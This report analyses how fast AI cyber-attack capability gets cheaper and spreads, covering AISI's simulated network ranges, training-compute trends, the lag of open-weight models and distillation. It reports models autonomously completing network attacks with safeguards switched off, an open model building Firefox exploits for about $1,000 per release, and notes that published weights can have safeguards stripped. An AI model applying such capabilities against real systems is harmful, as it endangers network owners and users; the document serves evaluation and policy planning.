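
The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a suite of 71 short, self-contained cyber puzzles and on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks where a model has to complete a long chain of steps without help. One range, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

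AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that success on the short tasks rises roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points. Suppose a model succeeds 40% of the time with a $1 budget and gains 5 points per doubling. It then reaches 50% at $4 and 60% at $16, so each further gain costs more than the last. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Runs with the 50-million limit still cost only about $10 on average and always less than $60.

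A larger budget can lower the cost of a success or raise it. Suppose a model never solves a hard task with a $2 budget, but solves it 10% of the time with $4, 30% with $10 and 35% with $40. If every run uses its whole budget, a success costs $40 with the $4 budget, about $33 with the $10 budget and about $114 with the $40 budget. AISI and the security company Irregular found the same pattern in their own tests. Cost per success first falls, because short runs stop too early, and then rises, because long runs spend more money on attempts that have already gone wrong.

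The Last Ones needs far more tokens than the short tasks. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares five models on this range with budgets of up to 100 million tokens. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025, stopped making progress before its budget ran out, so more money would probably not have helped. Three newer models were still improving at the limit. The newest, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, levelled off after completing most of the steps on average.

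### Cheaper at the same task, or able to do more?

McFadyen and colleagues separate three ways a new model can improve. It may solve tasks that earlier models could not (reach), solve the same tasks with fewer tokens (efficiency), or succeed more often on tasks within its reach (reliability). They count a task as within reach only if the model solves it in at least two separate runs, which excludes most lucky successes.

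The table compares the oldest and newest models on each test, using the regression estimates. The models span a year for the cyber tasks and ten months for the rest. The middle column shows the rise in the chance that a model can solve a task of average difficulty. The last column covers only tasks that every model could solve, so the harder tasks that newer models can solve don't distort it.

| Test | Gain in reach (percentage points) | Reduction in output tokens |
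|---|---|---|
| AISI's short cyber tasks | 49 | 2.5-fold |
| FrontierMath | 63 | too few shared tasks |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 25 | 1.6-fold |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 19 | no clear change |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 10 | 1.6-fold |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 4 | 1.3-fold |

Newer models use fewer tokens on the cyber tasks and are also more capable, and the gain in capability stands out more. Token use fell 2.5-fold over a year (a log rate of 0.91), which is modest next to Epoch AI's average price decline of 13-fold. The two figures measure different things, because McFadyen and colleagues count tokens used by the strongest models, while much of the price decline comes from smaller models with cheaper tokens. The gain in capability on FrontierMath is based on only 12 problems.

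Reliability also improved, by about 22 percentage points on the cyber tasks. If a model's success rate rises from 60% to 82% at the same cost per attempt, the cost of a success falls by 27%. But AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. A price study should therefore keep older models on its list while they are on sale.

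The simulated networks show most clearly that models can now complete tasks they couldn't before. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The later Mythos version was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

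AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no weaknesses that AISI planted. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run on this range, while their predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

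### A new level has no past price

No tested model could complete Zero Energy before GPT-6 Astra, so there is no past price trend to extend. A forecaster might borrow a trend from easier tasks, but would still have to guess the starting price. Suppose a planner in the summer of 2026 had assumed that this capability would first cost $10,000 a run and then get cheaper as fast as Roodman and Bye's newly reached levels do. The price would have taken about 20 months to reach $50, but it was already about $50 in the first results AISI published. The guess can also be too low, as when a high score on ARC-AGI-3 first cost hundreds of dollars a game.

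Across 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI finds that the fewest tokens any model needed rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled human would take, which makes the guess less arbitrary. The fitted exponent is between 0.7 and 1.0, so doubling the human time multiplies the tokens by 1.6 to 2. If a range that takes a human 20 hours needs 30 million tokens, one that takes 40 hours might need 49 to 60 million. But tasks vary widely around this trend, and the data include only tasks that some model has solved. The trend can give a rough estimate of how many tokens a longer task will need once a model can do it, but it can't be used to predict when a model will be able to.

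The $50 figure isn't a market price either, because AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, and a customer using the public version would not get the same result. Thesis9 also reports that no security team was watching the network and that a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. AISI's two earlier ranges were also undefended, and the models began with access to the network.

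In a simulation, a failed attempt only wastes tokens, but on a real network it may also alert the defenders. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on The Last Ones. If a model with that success rate can keep retrying, it will eventually succeed, on average for a little over three times the cost of one attempt. But if half of all failures led the defenders to shut the attacker out for good, the overall chance of success would be 0.3 / (1 − 0.35), or 46%, however much the attacker spent. No amount of spending would then achieve a 90% chance of getting in, even though the simulation implies a modest price for it.

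### When a small budget hides a capability

Tests can also make a capability look more expensive or rarer than it is. Evaluators limit tokens to save money and to keep results comparable, and a model that runs out of tokens scores zero, just like a model that could never have succeeded. Anyone who had tested models on The Last Ones with a limit of 10 million tokens would have concluded that no model could complete it at any price.

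AISI measures cyber ability partly by the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. It estimates that length for the best models at about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours with 50 million. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at the higher budget because newer models make better use of extra tokens. A small fixed budget therefore understates the ability of the newest models most.

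Suppose completing a task costs $40 in the first year, $10 in the second and $2.50 in the third. An evaluator who never spends more than $5 per attempt records no success until the third year. The price series then starts at $2.50, as if the capability were new, although it was already two years old and its price had been falling fourfold a year (a log rate of 1.39).

Extra tokens help much more on some benchmarks than on others. When McFadyen and colleagues raised token budgets beyond the usual published limits, scores rose by about 12 percentage points on both FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, but by only 0.3 on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench. The usual limit on SWE-Bench Pro was already high, at up to 16 million tokens. On HealthBench the models stopped improving early, possibly because they had no good way to check their own answers.

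Poor tooling has a similar effect. In the GDPval study, more than half of GPT-5's PDF files contained stray black squares. After the OpenAI team prompted the model to inspect its files before submitting them, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. In the cost formula, 5 points are worth $18 a task, far more than the fee for using GPT-5. The software around the model mattered even more for GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3.

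Some test conditions instead give models more help than they would get in real work. When McFadyen and colleagues told models whether each answer was right and let them try again, scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose by 25 points from the first attempt. Without that feedback, retries added only 9 points, even though any correct attempt counted. A user without an answer key can't get the 25-point gain just by paying for the tokens. The feedback is more realistic for cyber tasks, since an attacker usually finds out whether an attempt worked.

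Readers of published scores often can't tell which of these errors applies. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 sources that report results on the tests they used, and 69% did not state a token limit. They recommend publishing the whole curve of success against computing used, which indicates what both a well-funded group and someone with $10 could do.

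## How soon others catch up: training compute and the open-model lag

A closed model's provider can still apply its safeguards to everyone who uses the model, however cheap it becomes. Those safeguards no longer apply once someone outside the company has the model's parameters. Apart from theft, outsiders can get a model's parameters by training one themselves or by downloading one that somebody else trained and published.

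The price of building a model therefore determines how many groups could create one outside any existing provider's control. Once one of those groups publishes a model's parameters, everyone else needs only the hardware to run it. As AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains, nobody can undo such a release. People can copy the files, remove the safeguards and run the model on private machines.

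Building a model costs far more than using one. GPT-5.6 Luna answers a GPQA question for $0.0004. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model from December 2025, took 4.2 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. If a dollar rents enough hardware time for 10¹⁸ operations (a round number for illustration), the training run cost about $4.2 million, not counting wages, data and failed experiments.

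### Training compute at a fixed score

Ho and colleagues found in 2024 that the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell by a factor of about 3 a year (a log rate of 1.10) between 2012 and 2023. They looked only at pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. An analysis of models from 2023 to 2025 gives a much faster decline, by a factor of 16 or 57 a year (log rates of 2.78 and 4.04), depending on the averaging method.

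The analyst used Epoch AI's 2025 method for prices, which fits a separate trend line for each score level, but replaced price with training compute. The compute estimates came from Epoch AI and the scores from Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which averaged ten benchmarks at the time.

| Index score | Models on the line | Annual factor | Log rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 16 | 2.75 |
| 10 | 3 | 70 | 4.25 |
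| 15 | 6 | 11 | 2.39 |
| 20 | 8 | 8.6 | 2.15 |
| 25 | 7 | 210 | 5.35 |
| 30 | 5 | 17 | 2.81 |
| 35 | 5 | 26 | 3.25 |
| 40 | 6 | 16.5 | 2.80 |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000 | 10.31 |
| 50 | 2 | 2.1 | 0.75 |
| 55 | 2 | 11 | 2.42 |
| 60 | 2 | 5.7 | 1.74 |

The median rate across these lines is a factor of 16 a year. The figure of 57 is from a weighted average of the log rates that leaves out the levels from 50 upwards, where each line joins only two models. Leaving out the level of 45 as well, with the same weights, lowers the factor to about 25 a year (a log rate of 3.21).

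Compute fell about 330-fold along the line at 45, which covers less than seven months. The factor of 30,000 comes from extending that pace to a full year. The line starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less. The analyst concedes that algorithms did not improve tenfold in that week.

The problem got worse when the analyst included less certain compute estimates. These added Grok 4 to the data, with an estimated 5.0 × 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b came out four weeks later with 4.9 × 10²⁴, about a hundredth as much. With Grok 4 included, the fitted rate at a score of 50 exceeds 10¹⁶ a year, which is meaningless as a forecast.

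Errors in the compute estimates also bias the result, because a model whose compute is underestimated may set the trend, while one whose compute is overestimated usually drops out. An early version of the analysis gave a factor of about 200 a year because the compute figures for a couple of models were wrong.

A comparison of two models from Alibaba is easier to check. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Some seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed it with 7.8 × 10²³ training operations, an 11-fold reduction that is equivalent to about 47-fold a year (a log rate of 3.84). But the newer model reasons at length before it answers, and running it through the whole index cost about $38, roughly 11 times the $3.40 for the older model.

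### What the critics got right

One critic argued that the result came mainly from Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The critic said both developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily match them with much less. The critic suggested separate estimates for catching up with inefficiently trained models and with the GPT, Claude and Gemini series.

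The analyst had already removed the models on each line one at a time, recalculating which models belonged on it after each removal. Removing Grok 3 cuts the rate at a score of 45 from 30,000 to about 3,300 a year. Removing both disputed models lowers the weighted average only from 57 to 44 and leaves the median at 16. The lines for scores of 30, 35 and 40 never included either model, and their rates are between 16 and 26. The critic accepted that the original objection was wrong but preferred the median because outliers affect it less.

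The analyst found no such answer to the other objections. Later models have been tuned more to popular tests, and their training data is more likely to include leaked questions. Both raise scores without improving ability, so some of the apparent saving in compute isn't real. Removing models one at a time can't detect this because it affects nearly all recent models.

They also disagreed about reasoning training. The analyst counts it as real progress because it lets developers get more from the same pre-training. The critic replied that training compute used to be a fair measure of cost, but reasoning models move much of the cost from training to use, as the two Qwen models show. Which view is right depends on the question. An attacker who needs one working exploit may hardly care if it costs $20 instead of $2 to produce, but a company that wants to automate a million tasks will care a great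 deal about the same increase per task.

The compute figures also leave out most of the training that follows pre-training. This omission was probably small for most models in the data, but it may grow. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributed all the gains to later training. In an analysis that counts only pre-training, the improvement would appear to have required no additional compute.

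Missing models bias the result in the same direction. OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level first and may have used less compute, but nobody outside OpenAI has a good estimate of how much it used. Including it could have kept Grok 3 off the line and made the decline less steep.

Ho and colleagues tried much the same method in a 2025 paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They found that the training compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of about 10, but they considered the method unreliable. Overall, a threefold annual decline looks too slow for catching up on benchmark scores, and a factor of roughly 10 to 25 is a reasonable reading of the data. The decline for general ability is probably slower.

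These rates also describe followers, who can study and copy what the leaders have done, so the rates don't show how quickly the best developers' own methods improve.

### A forecast that nobody can score

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the index when it came out on 29 September 2025, after an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations of training. The analyst and the critic each recorded a forecast of the least training compute used for any model that would score 65 a year later.

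| Forecaster | Central forecast | 80% range | Implied annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | 3 × 10²³ | 6 × 10²² to 1 × 10²⁴ | 13 (2.54) |
| Analyst | 1.9 × 10²³ | 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 20 (3.00) |

The central forecasts differ by a factor of only 1.6, despite the long argument over method. The critic added, however, that this measure would probably overstate true progress.

The deadline has passed, but the published data can't settle either forecast, because Artificial Analysis has since replaced some of the index's tests with harder ones. The best closed model scored only 60 on version 4.1 in June 2026 (yaroslavvb, 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?*), so a score of 65 on that version is a much higher level of capability than the one in the forecast. Scoring the forecast properly would require running the old set of tests on the small models of 2026.

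Compute estimates are missing too. Epoch AI's data from May 2026 include one for Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, but lack them for most other models released that year.

A rough substitute is possible using Epoch AI's broad capability index. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 146.5 and Alibaba's small Qwen 3.5 Flash, released in February 2026, scored 144.9, a difference well within the margin of error. Qwen 3.5 Flash uses about as many parameters per token as Qwen3-30B-A3B. If Alibaba also trained it on about as much text, training took roughly 8 × 10²³ operations, which is within both ranges but above both central forecasts. But Alibaba may well have used more text, and another developer may have needed less compute by September.

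### How far behind are open-weight models?

Someone who can't afford to train a model has to wait for a developer to publish one. The open-model lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it.

Epoch AI measures the lag on its broad capability index. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, runs its own tests in several domains and estimates each model's capability from the tasks it solves. AISI compares models on cyber tasks. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, whose scale stays fixed over time.

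| Source | Date | What it measured | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Capability index, average | 3 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | Five domains, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Capability index, average since January | 4 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Several domains, GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber tasks, two models | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber index, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
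| Raschka | December 2026 | Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |

Some of the spread comes from the choice of end date. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released it on 4 November 2026. By 3 December Raschka put the lag at 93 days, because 29 more days had passed without a better open-weight model. The cyber figure of six to seven months also has an October end date. Z.ai had unveiled GLM-5.3 by 21 August, when the lag was about four to five and a half months.

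The lag is also sensitive to small differences in score, because the scores of new closed models rise in jumps. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months before that, and GPT-5 150.0 more than eight months before. If Kimi K2.6 had scored two points lower, which is well within its margin of error, GPT-5 would have been the first model to reach its level, and Kimi's lag would have been over three months longer. The rise in Epoch AI's average lag from three months to four is therefore weak evidence that the gap is widening.

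Extrapolating the lag is even riskier. In June 2026, Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* extended a straight line through the lag on the Intelligence Index and found, partly in jest, that it would reach zero on 3 December 2026. Raschka's figure of 93 days is for the same day. An earlier post, *How far do open weights trail the frontier*, used Epoch AI's index and found a noticeably different curve, in which the lag did not collapse at the end.

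*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, divides the history of language models into three eras instead of using a single series: early scaling, reasoning and agents. It argues that a benchmark can separate models only in its own period, since developers later learn to do well on it. For each era, SemiAnalysis used a different set of tests, most of which it ran itself, and served the open models with the software and hardware in use at the time.

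Cloutier and colleagues found that the time open-weight models took to match an era's first leading closed model halved with each new era. The lag behind the current best model can still stay the same, because closed developers also improve faster within each era. Three eras provide only two comparisons, and Cloutier and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of models is subjective.

Most people can't run the leading open-weight models at home. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, for example, each have about 700 billion parameters and need a server. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models within a year.

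### One model, five different lags

GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, shows how much the choice of test matters. Each row gives the closed model that GLM-5.2 matched on that test.

| Measure | Closed model at the same level | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own claim, coding tests | Between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | 2 or less |
| Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| CAISI's cyber tests | Opus 4.6 | 4.3 |
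| AISI's short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4.3 |
| CAISI's tests in all domains | GPT-5.2 | 6.1 |
| The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network | Opus 4.5 | 6.7 |

The lag is shortest on the developer's chosen coding tests and longest on The Last Ones, a 32-step network attack. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a model from five months earlier on AISI's short tasks, but on the longer Last Ones it scored below Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months before V4 Pro and was not among the best closed models for cyber work at release.

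CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes results on public tests and on PortBench, a test that CAISI has kept private. In PortBench, a model must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language, and hidden test cases determine the score.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mock AIME 2025 (public) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100 |
| GPQA Diamond (public) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
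| SWE-bench Verified (public) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| ExploitBench (public) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| PortBench (private) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |

GLM-5.2 scored slightly higher than Opus 4.8 on the mathematics and science tests. Both tests are close to saturation, so they left little room to show a large gap. Small choices in test setup also matter at this level. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommended for mathematics, and the scores were 5 to 10% lower without it.

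The two software tests show the contrast better because scores on both can still rise. GPT-5.5's odds of success (successes divided by failures) were 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on SWE-bench Verified and 5 times on PortBench. Exposure to the public test is one plausible explanation for the wider gap on PortBench. But PortBench requires a whole working program instead of a single repair, so the open-weight model may be weaker at larger jobs.

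ExploitBench suggests that factors other than secrecy also matter. Although the test is public, GPT-5.5's odds on it were 2.5 times GLM-5.2's. Models have to build attacks on recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and even the best models were far from a perfect score.

A test's age matters in a similar way. According to eWeek, GLM-5.3 scored 88.2 on version 2.1 of Terminal Bench, a test of command-line work, and 28.3 on version 3.0. Because scores stop at 100, no model could beat it by more than 12 points on the older version.

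Which of two models ranks higher can depend on the test. Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scores slightly higher than Grok 4, from July 2025, on Epoch AI's index. But a reader points out in the discussion of *How far behind are open models* that Grok 4 did better on ARC-AGI-2. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, had caught up with Grok 4 on the index but was still more than six months behind on ARC-AGI-2.

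Some test conditions make open-weight models look worse than they are. AISI did not tune its setup for them and says it probably underestimated them slightly. The comparisons also use versions of closed models that lack the usual safeguards and that ordinary customers can't buy. For a would-be attacker, GLM-5.2 may therefore be more useful than a stronger closed model that refuses to help.

### Distillation

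To distil a stronger model, a developer sends it many prompts, collects its answers and any visible reasoning, and discards answers that fail a check. The developer then trains its own model to produce similar text. This takes much less compute than discovering good solutions from scratch, but the new model's training compute doesn't include the compute used to build the stronger model.

The new model learns most about the kinds of prompts that the developer sent. Exam questions and short programming exercises are easy to collect and check, so a developer can cover them thoroughly. The unexpected situations that come up in real work are much harder to cover.

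Long tasks also magnify small differences in accuracy. Suppose the teacher gets each step right 99.9% of the time and the student 99%, and any mistake ruins the task. They look almost identical on a one-step question, but on a 200-step task the teacher succeeds 82% of the time and the student 13%. A student that can notice and fix its mistakes will do better, but it has to learn that skill too, and polished answers contain few examples of it.

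A provider's safeguards can leave further gaps. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) reported that Kimi K3 took full control of the target software in none of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the best US models did so in an average of 20. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models.

Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to improve Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 lags on cyber. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for cyber attacks, so answers collected from its models would contain few examples of those skills, while general knowledge and programming would transfer well.

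The results fit that explanation but don't establish it. The best closed models had made an unusually large jump in cyber ability only three months before Kimi K3 came out, so an open-weight model would have been behind with or without distillation. AISI had warned that its estimate of four to seven months did not predict how soon open-weight models would match that jump. Fable 5 had been publicly available for only about five weeks by then, which left little time to collect its answers and train on them.

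The gap in cyber skills did not last long. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without human help, about five months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview as the first model able to do so. They work for Anthropic, which has an interest in drawing attention to the risks of a model from its competitor Z.ai. But Epoch AI's cyber index also places GLM-5.3 (160) just below GPT-5.5 (162) and Mythos Preview (165), though some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

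### Work on which open models have caught up

Cloutier and colleagues argue that the open-weight models of summer 2026 are more useful than DeepSeek-R1, which caused a sensation in January 2025 but, they say, did no economically valuable work. They judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that earned Anthropic most of its revenue. They also report that Fireworks, which hosts open-weight models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's developer service at the end of March. Token counts overstate the work done if open-weight models write more tokens per task, but customers would be unlikely to pay for that volume if the answers were useless.

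Independent test results on software support the same conclusion. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that GLM-5.3 came second to Claude Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, a set of difficult software projects.

Where an open-weight model has caught up, it is often much cheaper to use. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Opus 4.6 and estimated $6.12 for GLM-5.2 at Z.ai's list prices. A similar comparison gave $12.50 for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Selecting tasks this way leaves only the easier ones, and the open-weight model is between about 2.5 and 45 times cheaper depending on the pair.

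Catching up can also mean succeeding at a task once, long before succeeding reliably. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do it. The best closed models were succeeding in six or seven of ten attempts. One success in ten may be enough for an attacker who can retry unnoticed, but a company that wants to automate a job needs far more reliability.

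The gap was larger on office work at Epoch AI. Mantell and Stewart report in Epoch AI's newsletter of 23 October 2026 that open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, on which the leading closed models did best.

However, evidence of catch-up also comes from real software, not just benchmarks. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes in six Firefox releases into working exploits before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release.

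## From a price trend to a proliferation forecast

At about $1,000 per release, turning Firefox's security fixes into working exploits is within the means of a small criminal group. Planners would like to know such dates in advance. The usual method takes the present price of a capability, assumes that it will keep falling at a constant rate, and works out when it will match the budget of the people they worry about:

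years until affordable = ln(price now / budget) / ln(annual factor)

The top of the fraction is the required fall in logs, and the bottom is the log rate.

### When would a $100,000 attack cost $1,000?

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving that a message or website is genuine. In July 2026 it was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found a weakness in HAWK that two years of expert review had missed. The work took about 60 hours, with occasional guidance from one researcher, and cost about $100,000 in model charges. The price would have to fall a hundredfold to reach $1,000, and ln 100 is 4.61.

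| Where the rate comes from | Annual factor | Log rate | Time until $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI 2025, fastest line | 900 | 6.80 | 8 months |
| Epoch AI 2025, median | 50 | 3.91 | 14 months |
| Epoch AI 2026, average | 13 | 2.56 | 22 months |
| MIT study, GPQA Diamond (rounded) | 5 | 1.61 | 34 months |
| Oxford index | 1.7 | 0.53 | nearly 9 years |

Depending on the study, the date falls between March 2027 and early 2035. The rate of price decline matters much more than the starting price. If the attack had really cost $200,000, the date would move by only three months, assuming the price falls by a factor of 13 a year. Changing that factor from 13 to 5 moves the date by a year.

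The average of 13 also ignores the slowdown as a level ages. If the log rate declines in a straight line from Roodman and Bye's 4.32 at the start to 1.55 two years later, the total fall after t years, in logs, is

4.32t − 0.69t²

This reaches 4.61 after about 16 months instead of 22. A much larger fall, however, takes longer if the rate slows than if it stays constant. Someone with $10 has to wait for a 10,000-fold fall, which takes 43 months at a constant 13 times a year, but 50 months if the logarithmic rate slows to 1.55 a year and stays there. If the rate instead keeps shrinking by the same proportion every year, the price levels off at about $22 and never reaches $10. Rates published for only two ages aren't enough to tell which of these will happen, so forecasts for very small budgets are mostly guesswork.

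### One discovery is not a capability level

The HAWK attack became free the day Anthropic published it with demonstration code, but the calculation treats it as something people will keep buying. The ability to find comparable flaws in other schemes could still spread, and the price of finding one depends on how often searches fail, which Anthropic doesn't report. If one search in five succeeded and each search cost $100,000, a flaw would cost $500,000 on average, and the forecast date would be seven or eight months later.

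Anthropic calls the HAWK attack and a result on the AES cipher the strongest it has found. Its wider search also produced less impressive results, such as improvements of less than tenfold to attacks on the SHA-1 hash function and the Salsa20 cipher. Choosing the best results makes such research look cheaper than it typically is, much as publishing the best of many variants makes a chatbot look better than it is. Even the two chosen results are hard to treat as one level of capability. Each cost about $100,000, but *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on the blog Cryptography Engineering, calls them "very different in quality".

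They also differ in how easy they are to check. The HAWK attack runs from start to finish, so the model could confirm that it worked. The AES attack applies to a version of the cipher weakened from 10 rounds to 7, and requires far more data than anyone could collect. Two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct. If their time cost $30,000 and the model's fee fell from $100,000 to $1,000, the price of a confirmed result would fall from $130,000 to $31,000, or only about fourfold.

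Finding a weakness is also different from exploiting it. The attack cut the expected number of operations needed to recover a key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, but larger keys remain impractical to break, and nobody was using HAWK to protect real systems. Even if we knew when this research would cost $1,000, we couldn't infer how much damage someone could do with that money.

### Who relies on a lead time

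Pilz, Heim and Brown set out the general argument in a 2023 paper, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. As training becomes more efficient, more groups can afford to build a model with a given level of capability, but the biggest spenders use the same efficiency gains to build more capable models. Dangerous capabilities should therefore appear first at a few large developers, which gives everyone else some time to prepare.

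The policy researcher Helen Toner calls this interval an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that using it to strengthen defences is more realistic, and less authoritarian, than trying to keep a capability from spreading. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar case, noting that controlling who develops and obtains advanced AI gets harder as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones. Neither argument depends on an exact date, but anyone who acts on them has to guess how long the interval will last.

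Epoch AI has supplied many of those guesses. In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier uses the range of price declines, 9 to 900 times a year, to argue for testing a capability thoroughly as soon as it appears. The testing might cost millions of dollars a year, but without it governments could fail to foresee what many people will soon be able to do cheaply. Epoch AI's review of 2025 goes further and predicts that anything leading models can do is likely to be "widely available and unrestricted in less than a year". It cites how quickly small open-weight models caught up on GPQA, MMLU, Chatbot Arena and the Artificial Analysis index, but a cheap model's score on these measures can overstate its general ability.

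Academic papers can rely on the same research group for evidence. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) states that cheaper open-weight models often follow expensive closed ones in less than a year, and cites two Epoch AI studies for this. The assumption of a short lead time therefore has fewer independent sources than there are documents using it.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of how long an agreement to restrain AI development could hold, includes a lead time in its equations. A follower starts six months behind the leader. It advances through its own research and also closes a fraction δ of the gap each month by picking up the leader's knowledge. In a simplified case where the follower does no research of its own and the leader advances by v units a month, the gap settles where δ × gap = v. The gap is then v/δ units, which puts the follower 1/δ months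 behind, so a six-month lag means that δ is one sixth. If the leader doubles its speed, the follower ends up six months behind again, but the gap in capability is twice as large. The lag in months can therefore stay the same while the difference in what the two can do grows.

Some laws set thresholds by a fixed amount of training compute instead of a date. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, from 2025, sets its threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶. If the compute needed for a given benchmark score falls 10- to 25-fold a year, developers can match the score of a model trained with 10²⁵ operations using a tenth of that compute within 9 to 12 months. At the older estimate of threefold a year, matching it takes about 25 months. DeepSeek-V3.2, trained with an estimated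 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations, is below both thresholds.

Developers' own safety frameworks mostly avoid this problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind require stronger precautions when a model shows specific dangerous capabilities, and it treats thresholds based on inputs such as compute only as a supplement. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) likewise defines frontier AI by capability, with no fixed limit on compute or parameters. A capability threshold doesn't go out of date as training gets cheaper, but it works only if tests can detect the capability.

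### Which way each error moves the date

Leaked questions, models tuned to a test, lucky scores and omitted checking costs all make the forecast date too early. Several other errors make it too late, because the price data omit a capability that already exists or a lower price that is already available.

The table applies an error of plausible size to the HAWK example, where the forecast at 13 times a year is 22 months.

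| Error | Illustration | Forecast is wrong by |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked questions | True log rate is 0.51 lower, the largest change in the Oxford study | 5 months too early |
| Tuned or lucky cheap model | True log rate is 0.46 lower, as in the Arena example | 5 months too early |
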